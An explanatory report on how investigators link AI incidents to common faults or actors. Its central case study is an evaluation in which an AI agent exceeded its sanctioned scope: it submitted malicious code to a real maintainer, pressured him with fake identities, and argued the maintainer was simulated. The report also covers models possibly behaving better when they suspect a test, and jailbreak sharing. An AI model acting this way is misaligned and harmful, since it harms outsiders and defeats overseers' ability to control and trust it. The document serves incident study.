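Measuring the false alarm rate would take a large test. To show with reasonable confidence that the rate is below 0.04%, researchers would need about 7,500 unlinked pairs without a single false link. As few as 123 incidents from different actors would supply that many pairs, but each incident would appear in 122 of them, so one unusually generic scam could raise the measured rate sharply, and a lucky selection of incidents could make it too low. A convincing test would need many more than 123 incidents, each with independent proof of who was responsible.

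## Showing that incidents share an underlying failure

Independent proof that incidents share a source may be easier to get when the source is a fault in an AI system rather than a person. An investigator with the right model and records can often run the system again, change one thing and see whether it still fails, whereas police can't have a burglar repeat a break-in under slightly different conditions. Resemblance between incidents then only suggests which possible shared causes to test first.

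Similarity between incidents is a less reliable sign of a shared fault than of a shared actor, because people have habits, whereas a fault's effects depend on where it occurs. For example, if the software around a model fails to filter out instructions hidden in web pages, an email assistant may leak private messages and a shopping assistant may make an unauthorised purchase. The two incidents would get a low similarity score, although one repair would prevent both.

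Different faults can also produce the same behavior. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* describes a customer-service assistant that gives generic advice whenever a limit on database requests stops it from looking up the customer's orders. A model that misread the orders could give the same advice, and the customer couldn't tell which fault had occurred.

Location is of little use for linking AI incidents, since a faulty model can fail in thousands of products at once. Dates can be more helpful, because faults often begin with a particular update. In May 2025, a change to the standing instructions of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Those conversations had little else in common, but an engineer could check whether the remarks began with the change and stopped when it was removed.

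### Grouping software crashes

Software engineers have faced this problem for decades. Microsoft's Windows Error Reporting collects reports of program crashes and automatically sorts them into groups, called buckets, using details such as the program's version and the point in the code where it crashed. *Debugging in the (Very) Large* (Glerum, Kinshumann and colleagues, 2009) describes the ideal bucket as one that contains every report of one bug and no others. Some of the system's rules split buckets that might mix several bugs, and others combine buckets that probably contain the same one. The rules can't get every case right, because a program may crash far from the mistake in the code that caused the crash.

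Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018) measured both kinds of error in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*. Fuzz testing means feeding a program huge numbers of altered inputs to make it crash. They examined 57,142 inputs that crashed one small program and that a popular testing tool had counted as distinct. They then applied the developers' repairs to the program and found that nine repairs together stopped all 57,142 inputs from crashing it.

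A second method grouped crashes by which functions were running at the time. It did better, but still split each bug's crashes into about 46 groups on average. It also combined crashes from different bugs. About 16% of one bug's groups also contained crashes from another. In five cases, the only crash that revealed a bug shared a group with crashes from a different bug. An engineer who examined one crash per group could have missed those bugs.

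If a bug's crashes were spread evenly over 46 groups, two of them would fall into the same group about 2% of the time. Real groups vary in size, which would raise this hit rate. Crash reports also contain exact technical details that news reports about AI lack, so there is little reason to expect better results from grouping AI incidents by how similar they look.

### What a rerun needs and what it can prove

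Klees and colleagues established the true groups by repairing the program and seeing which crashes stopped. An investigator can apply the same idea to an AI system, but needs to reconstruct much more than a single input:

- the exact version of the model
- the instructions from the developer and the user, and the rest of the conversation
- the tools the model could use, and what they returned
- the software that connected the model to those tools

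*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recommends that developers and deployers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about tools, so that investigators can request them. Gaps in these records can prevent a rerun from reproducing the incident. For example, if the records don't include a web page that contained a hidden instruction, and someone has since edited the instruction out, the model won't encounter it in the rerun.

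Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a few reruns without a failure do not rule out a suspected fault. If a failure occurs in 1% of runs, an investigator needs about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Let r₁ be the failure rate with the suspected fault present, and r₀ the rate after someone removes the fault and leaves everything else unchanged. The share of failures that would not have happened without the fault is

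(r₁ − r₀) / r₁

If removing the fault cuts the failure rate from 20% to 2%, the fault was necessary for about 90% of the failures. This assumes the repair causes no new failures.

An investigator can test whether two incidents share a fault by making the same repair in both situations and seeing whether both failure rates fall. The repair has to be specific to the suspected fault. Cutting off internet access, for example, would stop attacks by a model that ignores its limits and by one that has misunderstood them, so it wouldn't show whether the two have the same fault.

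### The UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 incident

The most detailed public example comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In July 2026 it ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times across seven models. In each run, an AI agent had to find protected data on a simulated network. AISI gave the agents access to the real internet and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse.

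Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations across ten runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

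AISI did not count the 19 actions as separate incidents, because most came from one agent's sustained effort. The runs were not all independent either, because one agent left public messages explaining how to reuse its accounts and materials, and later agents found and used them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs. Some of those nine may look alike because one agent built on another's work, so they are weaker evidence of a recurring fault than nine independent runs would be.

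Several conditions contributed besides the open internet access. AISI had no monitoring designed for the evaluation and had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt also led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the intended limits. AISI points out that the prompt doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because in other runs agents went beyond those limits even with the instructions they needed.

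### How AISI replayed the attack

Mythos 5 had described the people it was attacking as "personas", so it might have attacked them because it thought they were fictional. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better information would have stopped it.

AI agents on long tasks periodically summarise their work and continue from the summary. The researchers produced a summary from the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code. They removed wording that falsely suggested a simulation, then added up to 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test and that the internet was real. They let the model continue from each version for up to 50 turns.

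The researchers used nine versions, with 0 to 16 clarifications in steps of two, and ran each 25 times. To prevent real harm, they had another AI system without internet access imitate the websites and tools. Starting from the same summaries, they also asked the model directly whether an attack would be within the rules and whether it would harm a real person.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But even with all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in all 25 replays.

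Mythos 5's attack rate did not fall as the researchers supplied more information, so a lack of information alone is a poor explanation for the attacks. When asked, the model could draw the right conclusion from the same summary.

The researchers then added a section that explicitly told the model not to attack. It still attacked in three of 25 replays, or 12%, compared with 100% before. With so few replays, the true rate could plausibly be between about 3% and 31%. By the formula above, the instruction would have prevented 88% of the attacks. But the missing instruction is not necessarily the underlying fault, because a remedy can work even if its absence didn't cause the problem.

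The replays also began after the agent had chosen its target and prepared the code, so they help explain why it did not stop, but not why it took unsanctioned actions in only nine of the original 43 runs.

### From the trigger to the underlying fault

When the researchers asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, it often gave bad reasons for saying no. In 90% of its responses, it cited a project file containing instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence that the maintainer was artificial, though many human programmers keep such files. Another argument was that a responsible test would never direct an agent at a stranger, so the maintainer must be part of the test. This assumed that the test's designers had intended the attack.

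Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 types of invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used them more often than the other models tested, including less capable Claude models, so a lack of ability does not explain them well. The researchers call the pattern "motivated reasoning" and suggest that training may have favoured models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish a task.

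That is a plausible account of the underlying fault, but the replays did not test it. They show how the model responded to different information at one point in the attack, but not which part of its training made it respond that way. To test the account, someone would have to train otherwise similar models with and without the suspected incentive, then replay the attack with each. Outsiders can't do this for Mythos 5, and Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence about training is indirect.

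### Do other models have the same fault?

Järviniemi and colleagues ran the replays with seven models. Six of them, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, frequently attacked in conditions where they answered, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. But the result depended partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, all from Anthropic, showed a clear gap between their answers and their behaviour.

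The researchers also tested eight models on 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges, each of which gave the model a chance to attack someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Developer | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason given in runs without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 300 | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
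| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 500 | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 300 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 300 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both have a rate of 0%, but their stated reasons differ. GPT-5.5's reasons were mostly practical obstacles, so it might attack if an attack were easier. The rate for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because 153 of its 200 runs reached the limit on how much text the model could process.

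Models can also have high rates for different reasons. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. If it believed this, its attacks may not show the same failure as Mythos 5's, although they still broke the rules of the task.

The low rates of the newer Claude models are also hard to interpret. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that someone was testing its alignment (whether it reliably acts as intended) in only 2% of runs, while the newer models suspected this more often. Anthropic may have reduced the fault in later models, or those models may behave better when they suspect a test. Attack rates alone can't distinguish these explanations, so even a controlled rerun doesn't always provide clear ground truth.

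### Similar incidents with different causes

Anthropic had incidents that looked much like AISI's. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. All four happened in evaluations that one partner had built. Claude's instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet.

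The connection is a strong candidate for a common cause because Claude could not have reached the outside systems without it, and correcting the partner's configuration would have addressed all four cases. An analyst comparing only the models might have missed this, because one incident from January 2026 involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and another involved Mythos 5.

Finding all the cases was hard even for Anthropic, which had the records. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four. The company later scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar or greater severity.

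AISI's incident had a different immediate cause, because it had opened the internet connection deliberately. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that people had wrongly lumped such incidents together. OpenAI's agents had found a way out of containment, while earlier tests by Anthropic and Meta had accidental internet connections. Martin saw a lack of monitoring as the common failure.

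Under the strict definition of same cause, these organisations had the same kind of failure rather than one shared fault, because better monitoring at AISI would not have stopped OpenAI's agents. The comparison is still useful to anyone designing an evaluation, because all of these organisations may need the same safeguard.

The models' behaviour may have a common cause, even though the connections had different causes. Mythos 5 was biased towards calling its targets simulated in both AISI's and Anthropic's investigations.

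### When different companies' models make the same mistakes

Two products that make the same mistake may run on the same model or on different ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, models that chose randomly among the wrong answers would agree a third of the time.

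Models from the same developer or with similar designs tended to make more similar errors. But larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their developers and designs differed. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

An investigator who assumes that unrelated models agree only by chance could badly overestimate the evidence for a shared supplier. Suppose two products running on the same model agree on 90% of their wrong answers. If unrelated models agreed on a third of theirs, the rate expected by chance, each match would have a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.333, or 2.7, and ten independent matches would have a combined ratio of about 20,600. If unrelated models agree on 60%, the ratio is only 1.5 for each match and about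 58 for ten.

Different developers may train on the same incorrect web pages, use similar methods or train one model on another's answers. A misleading question can also cause models with little in common to make the same error. Even the arguments that Mythos 5 used to dismiss the maintainer as simulated appeared in the output of models from both Anthropic and OpenAI.

Only some of these explanations involve a single fault. If two companies train on the same faulty dataset, its errors may be a common cause of incidents at both. If the companies independently reward their models for finishing tasks regardless of the consequences, each has made the same mistake. In both cases the products have different suppliers, and each company may need to retrain its own model. Researchers could test whether the dataset is responsible by training models with and without the suspect pages and comparing their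 answers.

### Harm after long chatbot conversations

A common cause is harder to establish when the evidence is scattered reports about people. Several lawsuits allege that chatbots harmed users over long conversations by affirming delusions or suicidal thoughts. One suspected cause is excessive agreeableness, which researchers call sycophancy.

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it overly flattering and agreeable. The company withdrew the update within days. OpenAI said that several changes, including one to make better use of user feedback, "had looked beneficial individually" but may have caused the problem together. An investigator who added each change separately to the old model might therefore find nothing wrong. Removing one change at a time from the faulty version would be a better test.

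Some evidence suggests that sycophancy connects the reports. OpenAI has confirmed that one version of the model was sycophantic, and several lawsuits describe GPT-4o affirming what distressed users told it. In August 2025 OpenAI also acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. Sycophancy and weakening safeguards could each contribute to the same harm.

But the withdrawn update can't explain all the cases, because two of them involve deaths that came before it. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, parents allege that GPT-4o encouraged their 16-year-old son's suicidal thoughts over several months. He died on April 11, 2025, two weeks before the update. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* concerns a 14-year-old who died in February 2024 after long conversations with chatbots from another company, Character.AI.

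A broader explanation could still be right. GPT-4o may have been too agreeable before the update, and other chatbots may have had similar problems. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* notes that users may give better ratings to agreeable answers than to correct ones, so training on their feedback can encourage sycophancy. If several companies trained their models this way, similar harms could follow even if the companies had no model or supplier in common.

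The number of reports is weak evidence for any of these explanations. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With more than 800 million weekly users, that is over a million people. Some of them would have died by suicide whether or not the chatbot made their condition worse, and news coverage may mention the chatbot either way. The transcripts are better evidence because they show what the chatbot told each person.

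If OpenAI has kept the relevant versions and transcripts, an investigator could give the same messages to the versions of GPT-4o from before, during and after the update. If one version affirmed dangerous plans in 20% of reruns and another in 2%, that would be strong evidence of a fault in the first. It would not prove that the fault caused a particular death, because nobody can rerun the user's side of the conversation. A different early reply might have led the person to write different messages, seek help or leave the chat.

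### Frameworks for finding causes

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* proposes organising such hypotheses by three kinds of causal factor, partly by adapting methods used to investigate human error in fields such as aviation.

| Kind of factor | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System | Training data and feedback, learning methods, standing instructions, and the software around the model | Software that fails to filter out hidden instructions |
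| Contextual | The task, the available tools and the information the agent receives | A web page that contains hidden instructions |
| Cognitive | Errors in observing, understanding, deciding or acting | The agent mistakes the hidden instructions for the user's request |

System and contextual factors lead to cognitive errors. A cognitive error, like the point where a program crashes, is closest to the harm but may be far from the original fault. Grouping incidents by cognitive error alone would merge many different faults, because an agent can misunderstand a request for many reasons, while grouping them by context would often split one fault into several. An investigator looking for a common fix should therefore focus mainly on system factors, although these are the hardest to see from outside.

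Public databases contain little of the evidence needed to show that incidents share an underlying failure. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database and found only 48 tagged as having a public response. It contrasts these records with those of the first pedestrian death involving a self-driving car. Official investigators published detailed reports on that crash, and a researcher used them, along with other accounts, to identify 24 sources of risk. With only a few news articles, a researcher might have identified one or two.

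*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* identifies the lack of standard requirements for monitoring and reporting as a significant gap. No system for recording near misses is widely adopted either, though these records could reveal a fault before it causes serious harm. Automated monitoring also leaves gaps. In one study of generative AI cloud services, people rather than monitors reported 38.3% of incidents.

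There is also no agreement on whether a recurring failure counts as one incident or many, or on how to count harm when one model fails in several separate products. A database could record each event separately and link them all to the suspected fault, which would make it unnecessary to choose. If a rerun ruled out the fault, an investigator could then remove a link and still keep the record of the event.

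Even developers and deployers may lack the information needed to rerun an incident. *Open Problems* notes that they can't always monitor the context users supply, and that the memory systems of current AI agents may not preserve enough information to trace one. Fuller logs would help, but they would also store more of users' private conversations.

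## Linking incidents across companies

One company's logs cover only what happened on its own systems, so even complete logs would not be enough for many investigations. A fraud ring may write messages with one company's model, make pictures with another's, find victims on a social network and collect the money through a bank. Each organisation then has evidence the others lack.

### Who holds which evidence

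OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam, "Date Bait", that very likely operated from Cambodia. The scammers posed as a dating agency for young men in Indonesia. Their social media advertisements led victims to a chatbot and then to Telegram, where the scammers pressed them for larger and larger payments. The table shows who could see which part of such a scam.

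| Who | What they can see | What they usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| AI company | Prompts, answers, and account details such as email and payment information | Whether anyone used the text or lost money |
| Social media platform | Advertisements, posts and the accounts behind them | Which model wrote the text |
| Bank | Transfers and the accounts that received them | The conversations that led to them |
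| Victim | The messages and the loss | Who sent the messages, and who else received them |
| Public database | News reports and company announcements | The records behind them |

OpenAI had unusually good evidence in this case, because the scammers had ChatGPT write daily reports on each target, with an estimate of how much they could take in a final payment. The scammers' inputs suggested that they were dealing with hundreds of people at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI could not verify these figures because its main evidence was what the scammers had typed, but banks and victims could have checked them.

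A public database is further removed from the evidence. OECD's *OpenAI Blocks Russian ChatGPT Accounts Used for Disinformation Campaign* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor, summarises news about accounts that OpenAI found and blocked. Because such an entry relies on OpenAI's conclusions, it can't be used to check them.

Public posts can sometimes fill gaps in a company's logs. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) examines accounts on X that falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. None of them appeared to have posted text from OpenAI's models, so OpenAI could not use its logs to connect them to "Tech and Tariffs", the operation it was investigating. But they reposted and interacted with accounts in that operation, and accounts from both groups quoted the same unrelated post within a few hours. OpenAI concluded that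 they were probably one network. X could test this better because it can compare how and from where people logged in.

Some evidence is not available to any AI company. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The same user later had ChatGPT edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without OpenAI's model. The reports also described operators running AI models on their own systems. OpenAI learned of this only because the user returned to ChatGPT to edit the reports.

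### The actor behind "A2Z"

OpenAI's *Operation "A2Z"* (2024) describes accounts that used OpenAI's models to write comments for fake personas on X and Facebook. Many of the comments praised Azerbaijan. OpenAI disrupted the operation in early June 2024, and the social media accounts it had identified stopped posting. Some started posting again in late August. A few of their new posts appeared to be AI-generated, but the text had not come from OpenAI's models.

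OpenAI therefore had a sign that the operators had found another tool, but it could not tell which one from its own records. In April 2025, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) described a commercial "influence-as-a-service" operation that used Claude to run over 100 social media accounts. Anthropic did not identify the actor. Six months later, OpenAI linked that operation to the actor behind A2Z and credited Anthropic's "timely and detailed reporting" with making the connection possible.

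The table compares the two operations, with some of the themes in the second taken from a summary by The Hacker News (2025).

| | A2Z | The operation Anthropic found |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms | X and Facebook | X and Facebook |
| Accounts identified | About 150 | Over 100 |
| Type of business | Possibly commercial | Apparently a commercial service with several clients |
| Use of AI | Managing personas, writing replies, making images | Managing personas, writing replies, writing prompts for image generators, deciding when to like or share posts |
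| Themes | Azerbaijan, energy for Europe, investment in the United Arab Emirates, US and European politics | Business in the United Arab Emirates, energy security in Europe, Iranian identity, Kenyan politics |

The resemblance suggests a possible link, but it would be weak evidence by itself. Several firms selling this service could have clients in the United Arab Emirates, and The Hacker News doesn't list Azerbaijan, A2Z's main theme, among the interests the later operation served.

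OpenAI does not say what matched. It may have had stronger evidence, because both companies had identified social media accounts that posted their models' text. If some of the same accounts appeared in both investigations, they would connect the operations directly. Outsiders don't know whether this happened, so they have to take the link largely on trust.

Working alone, Anthropic would have seen what appeared to be a new operation, and OpenAI would have known that some accounts had returned but not that the actor was running a large operation on a competitor's model.

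The link also makes the original ban look less successful. In 2024 OpenAI argued that A2Z's reliance on AI had made it "unusually vulnerable" to disruption, because removing one tool interfered with so many parts of its work. If the link is right, that vulnerability lasted only until the actor found another supplier.

### The dating-app network

In September 2026 Anthropic described an app studio in China that ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human. About three quarters of the profiles were AI personas. Over two weeks in April, more than 4,700 of these personas talked with at least 25,000 people, who had to buy coins to keep talking once their allowance ran out.

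The studio used models from several providers, each for different work:

- Claude wrote the personas' side of the conversations, about 2.36 million messages in two weeks.
- A small model from another provider suggested replies for paid workers, real people whom the studio had recruited to make video calls and follow users on social media. It also rated faces for attractiveness and moderated photos and voice recordings.
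- An image-editing model made pictures for the profiles.

A search for similar behaviour would probably not have connected these uses, as with the Korean-language accounts that each kept to one job. The uses were connected through the design of the apps, which combined the models' work.

Anthropic does not explain how it learned of the other models. But the studio had also used Claude to build the apps, and Anthropic cites the developers' documentation, so Anthropic's records probably contained at least part of the design. A company that had supplied only the pictures probably would not have seen that design.

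Even Anthropic could not have recognised the fraud from one conversation, because the instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary companion app and the payments and false advertising were not visible in it. Apple and Google could see the apps in their stores, but the studio had varied the code to evade checks for related apps. A user of one app was unlikely to know about the others.

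Anthropic shared its findings with the other AI providers and gave Apple and Google details about the apps. This mattered because banning the Claude accounts would not have removed the apps or ended the studio's access to other models. Anthropic counted conversations but gave no figure for how much money users had lost. App stores and payment companies are better placed to estimate those losses.

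### Hard matches and overlapping behaviour

A hard match is an identical identifier, such as an email address or a payment card, that appears in two cases. OpenAI's October 2025 report describes one in a case called "Phish and Scripts", in which Chinese-language accounts used ChatGPT to develop malware and write phishing emails. At least one account was registered with an email address that had also reportedly sent phishing messages.

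Finding this match required records from more than one company. OpenAI knew which address had registered the account, while security researchers knew which addresses had sent the phishing messages. Two security companies, Proofpoint and Volexity, had already published reports on similar activity, which they track as UNK_DROPPITCH and UTA0388.

The other evidence was less specific. The operators were interested in Taiwan's semiconductor industry and in critics of the Chinese Communist Party, and some of their code resembled malware the security companies had described. OpenAI said that the activity "overlaps" with what those companies had described, but did not claim that every account belonged to the same group. That caution was sensible, because a matching address may connect only one account to the phishing messages, and linking the other accounts to it takes further evidence.

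OpenAI reported no such match for the Korean-language accounts, only the overlap with the campaign that Trellix had described. It said the same operators might have used ChatGPT, but it found no evidence that its models had generated the campaign's malware.

Likelihood ratios show why the two kinds of evidence should be described differently. The table uses invented frequencies and the assumption from the earlier database example that one pair in 1,874 is linked.

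| Evidence about two cases | How often one actor's cases show it | How often different actors' cases show it | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same email address, which strangers rarely share | 5% | 1 in 10 million | 500,000 | 99.6% |
| Same email address, where sellers often resell accounts | 5% | 1 in 100,000 | 5,000 | 73% |
| Same language, working hours and topics | 80% | 2% | 40 | 2% |
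| No shared address | 95% | Almost 100% | 0.95 | 0.05% |

A hard match can be very strong evidence of a common actor, but its absence is only weak evidence against one, because most actors will not reuse an address. The missing match in the Korean-language case therefore gives little reason to think the operators were different people.

As with stolen keys, the strength of a match depends on how often strangers share the identifier. Anthropic found the same commercial VPN address in two of three surveillance cases that it linked to Chinese security bodies. A VPN routes many customers' traffic through its own computers, so unrelated customers can appear under one address. An exact match on a VPN address may therefore be weaker evidence of a common actor than a match on an unusual private project.

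### The Frontier Model Forum

AI companies can share evidence by publishing it, contacting one another directly, or going through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. In March 2025 the forum's members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about risks from advanced AI. The participants are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026).

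The agreement covers three categories of information:

- vulnerabilities, such as ways to bypass a model's safeguards
- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or manipulate them
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks

Members may use what they receive to build profiles of threat actors, so the agreement seems to let them look for a common actor. But the forum deliberately kept its scope narrow, and none of the categories mentions scams or influence operations. The dating-app studio used fraudulent accounts, which might count as unauthorised access even if the dating fraud itself doesn't qualify. A2Z is harder to fit into any category.

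The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reports that members have shared security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around safeguards. Members have also used their information-sharing agreement to develop guidance and test data on biological and cyber risks.

These results are useful, but the update doesn't give the number of exchanges or an example of a linked actor. In November 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) described the details of how companies implement and use the agreement as unclear. The later updates explain the categories and permitted uses, but outsiders still can't judge how well the agreement works for linking actors.

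News reports in April 2026 described AI companies also sharing information about distillation. Cooperation makes sense here because a developer that copies one company's model has a reason to copy others, and may reach them through the same resellers. But comparing accounts might identify only the reseller rather than the developer.

The forum's information sharing does not cover companies outside it. The operators in "Phish and Scripts", for example, researched how to automate their work with DeepSeek's model, and DeepSeek is not a member. The forum plans to try sharing with other frontier developers, which would help with models that companies run for their users, but not with models that people run on their own computers.

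### Limits from antitrust and privacy law

The forum's members compete, so antitrust law limits what they can safely exchange. Competitors learn little about each other's business from a list of malicious email addresses, but information about prices, sales or ordinary customers could help them coordinate. Agreeing to ban the same customer would also be riskier than sharing a warning and letting each company decide.

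The forum considers its legal arrangements compliant with antitrust law but gives no details. In a useful precedent from cybersecurity, the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Sharing technical indicators is closer to that precedent than giving a competitor broad access to customer accounts would be.

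Privacy law also complicates sharing, because email addresses, IP addresses and conversations can all be personal data. The EU's data protection regulation recognises preventing fraud as a legitimate reason to process such data, but companies must still share only what they need to. Conversations are especially difficult because they may contain information about victims and other innocent people.

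Companies can compare some identifiers, such as email addresses, without exchanging a readable list. Each company converts its addresses into codes by the same method, so identical addresses produce identical codes. A competitor learns less this way, although someone who already suspects an address can convert it and look for a match. Changing one character of an address changes its code, so the method finds only exact matches and would miss the nearly identical addresses that Bollé and Casey looked for.

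To help judge how distinctive a behavioural feature is, one company could ask another how many accounts show it and receive only a count. This would avoid transferring thousands of conversations, although a very small count could still reveal something about an individual.

### What companies must report to governments

A government office that receives reports from several companies could compare the reports without showing any company its competitors' data. The main rules in California, New York and the European Union make this possible in principle, but none is designed to link incidents to a common actor.

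| Rule | What companies report | Who receives it | Usual deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Critical safety incidents | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Serious incidents | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

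California's definition is narrow. It includes catastrophic harm, a loss of control that causes death or injury, and some cases of a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. The developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's law is similar. A2Z and the dating apps would probably not qualify in either state, so neither law would have brought the evidence together.

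The European code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act separately requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents. These include deaths, serious harm to health or property, and major disruption of critical infrastructure. A large fraud might count as serious harm to property, but it's not obvious that the dating-app network would.

California's Office of Emergency Services has a single portal where developers and members of the public can submit incident reports confidentially, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The office's staff could notice that two developers had reported similar failures. But the law requires reports to include little more than the date, a short description, why the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model. This information may be enough to suggest a common failure but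 not to prove one, and it includes no account details for the office to compare.

Outsiders will have less to work with, because the law exempts the reports from public records requests and provides for a yearly report with anonymised, combined information (Counsel Stack). The first yearly report is due on January 1, 2027 (State of California, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*). CalMatters (2025) points out that it will not show which AI models pose a threat. A researcher could use it to learn how often developers report a type of incident, but not to show that two incidents involved the same model.

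The EU's AI Office is better placed to find common failures. The code asks companies for the chain of events, the model involved, a root cause analysis, and relevant patterns such as near misses. If two developers reported failures after using the same faulty component, the office might notice the connection. It would still need technical records, and perhaps a rerun, to confirm the cause.

One incident may also produce reports in all three places, so anyone who combined the reports would have to merge those about the same event. A report made to New York within 72 hours could give a different cause from one made to California two weeks later, simply because the developer had learned more. The Frontier Model Forum represents companies that have to file these reports, but it reasonably warns that short deadlines can make reports unreliable if companies are expected to have already found the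 root cause.

### When repetition looks like confirmation

Companies that share evidence can also pass mistakes to each other. One risk is false corroboration, in which several sources appear to support a claim independently but rely on the same evidence.

The AI Incident Database has five reports on the case that Anthropic published in April 2025 and OpenAI later linked to A2Z. One, The Hacker News' *Claude AI Exploited to Operate 100+ Fake Political Personas* (2025), summarises Anthropic's account. Another, ChannelE2E's *Anthropic Flags AI-Driven Influence and Cybercrime Operations* (2025), cites The Hacker News. Neither report independently confirms Anthropic's findings.

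Treating repeated evidence as independent can make a weak link look strong. Suppose three companies each have independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 20. The combined ratio is 20 × 20 × 20, or 8,000. If one pair in 1,874 is linked, this evidence raises the probability that this pair is linked to about 81%. If two of the companies are only repeating the first, the ratio is still 20 and the probability is about 1%. A reader who sees three companies name the same actor can't tell which case applies unless the companies explain their evidence.

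Sharing a tip can create a less obvious form of dependence. Anthropic began investigating suspected political manipulation in Kenya after OpenAI told it that an actor had returned to OpenAI's platform. Anthropic found an account that produced batches of exactly 50 posts, many praising a government minister. It did not claim that the account belonged to the actor OpenAI had seen.

That restraint was right. Anthropic notes that Kenyan agencies commonly pay local influencers to promote political messages, so a search for this kind of activity may succeed whoever is behind it. Suppose Anthropic had a 90% chance of finding such an account if OpenAI's actor used Claude, and a 60% chance if it didn't. The discovery would have a likelihood ratio of only 1.5, and OpenAI would mostly be counting its own suspicion twice if it treated the discovery as strong confirmation.

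Ambiguous wording can hide whether attributions are independent. Anthropic describes its attribution of the Russian espionage operation GTG-20006 as "consistent with public reporting" that links the actor to Midnight Blizzard, another name for APT29. This could mean that Anthropic reached the same conclusion from its own evidence, or that it relied on the public reports. If other companies then cite Anthropic, one original judgement could look like several independent ones.

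Companies can provide real confirmation when they check different records. OpenAI's *Operation "STORM-2035"* (2024) reports that OpenAI found text from its models on an Instagram account and shared the information. Meta, which owns Instagram, then confirmed the account's connection to an Iranian network. Meta knew where to look, but it had records of the account that OpenAI couldn't see.

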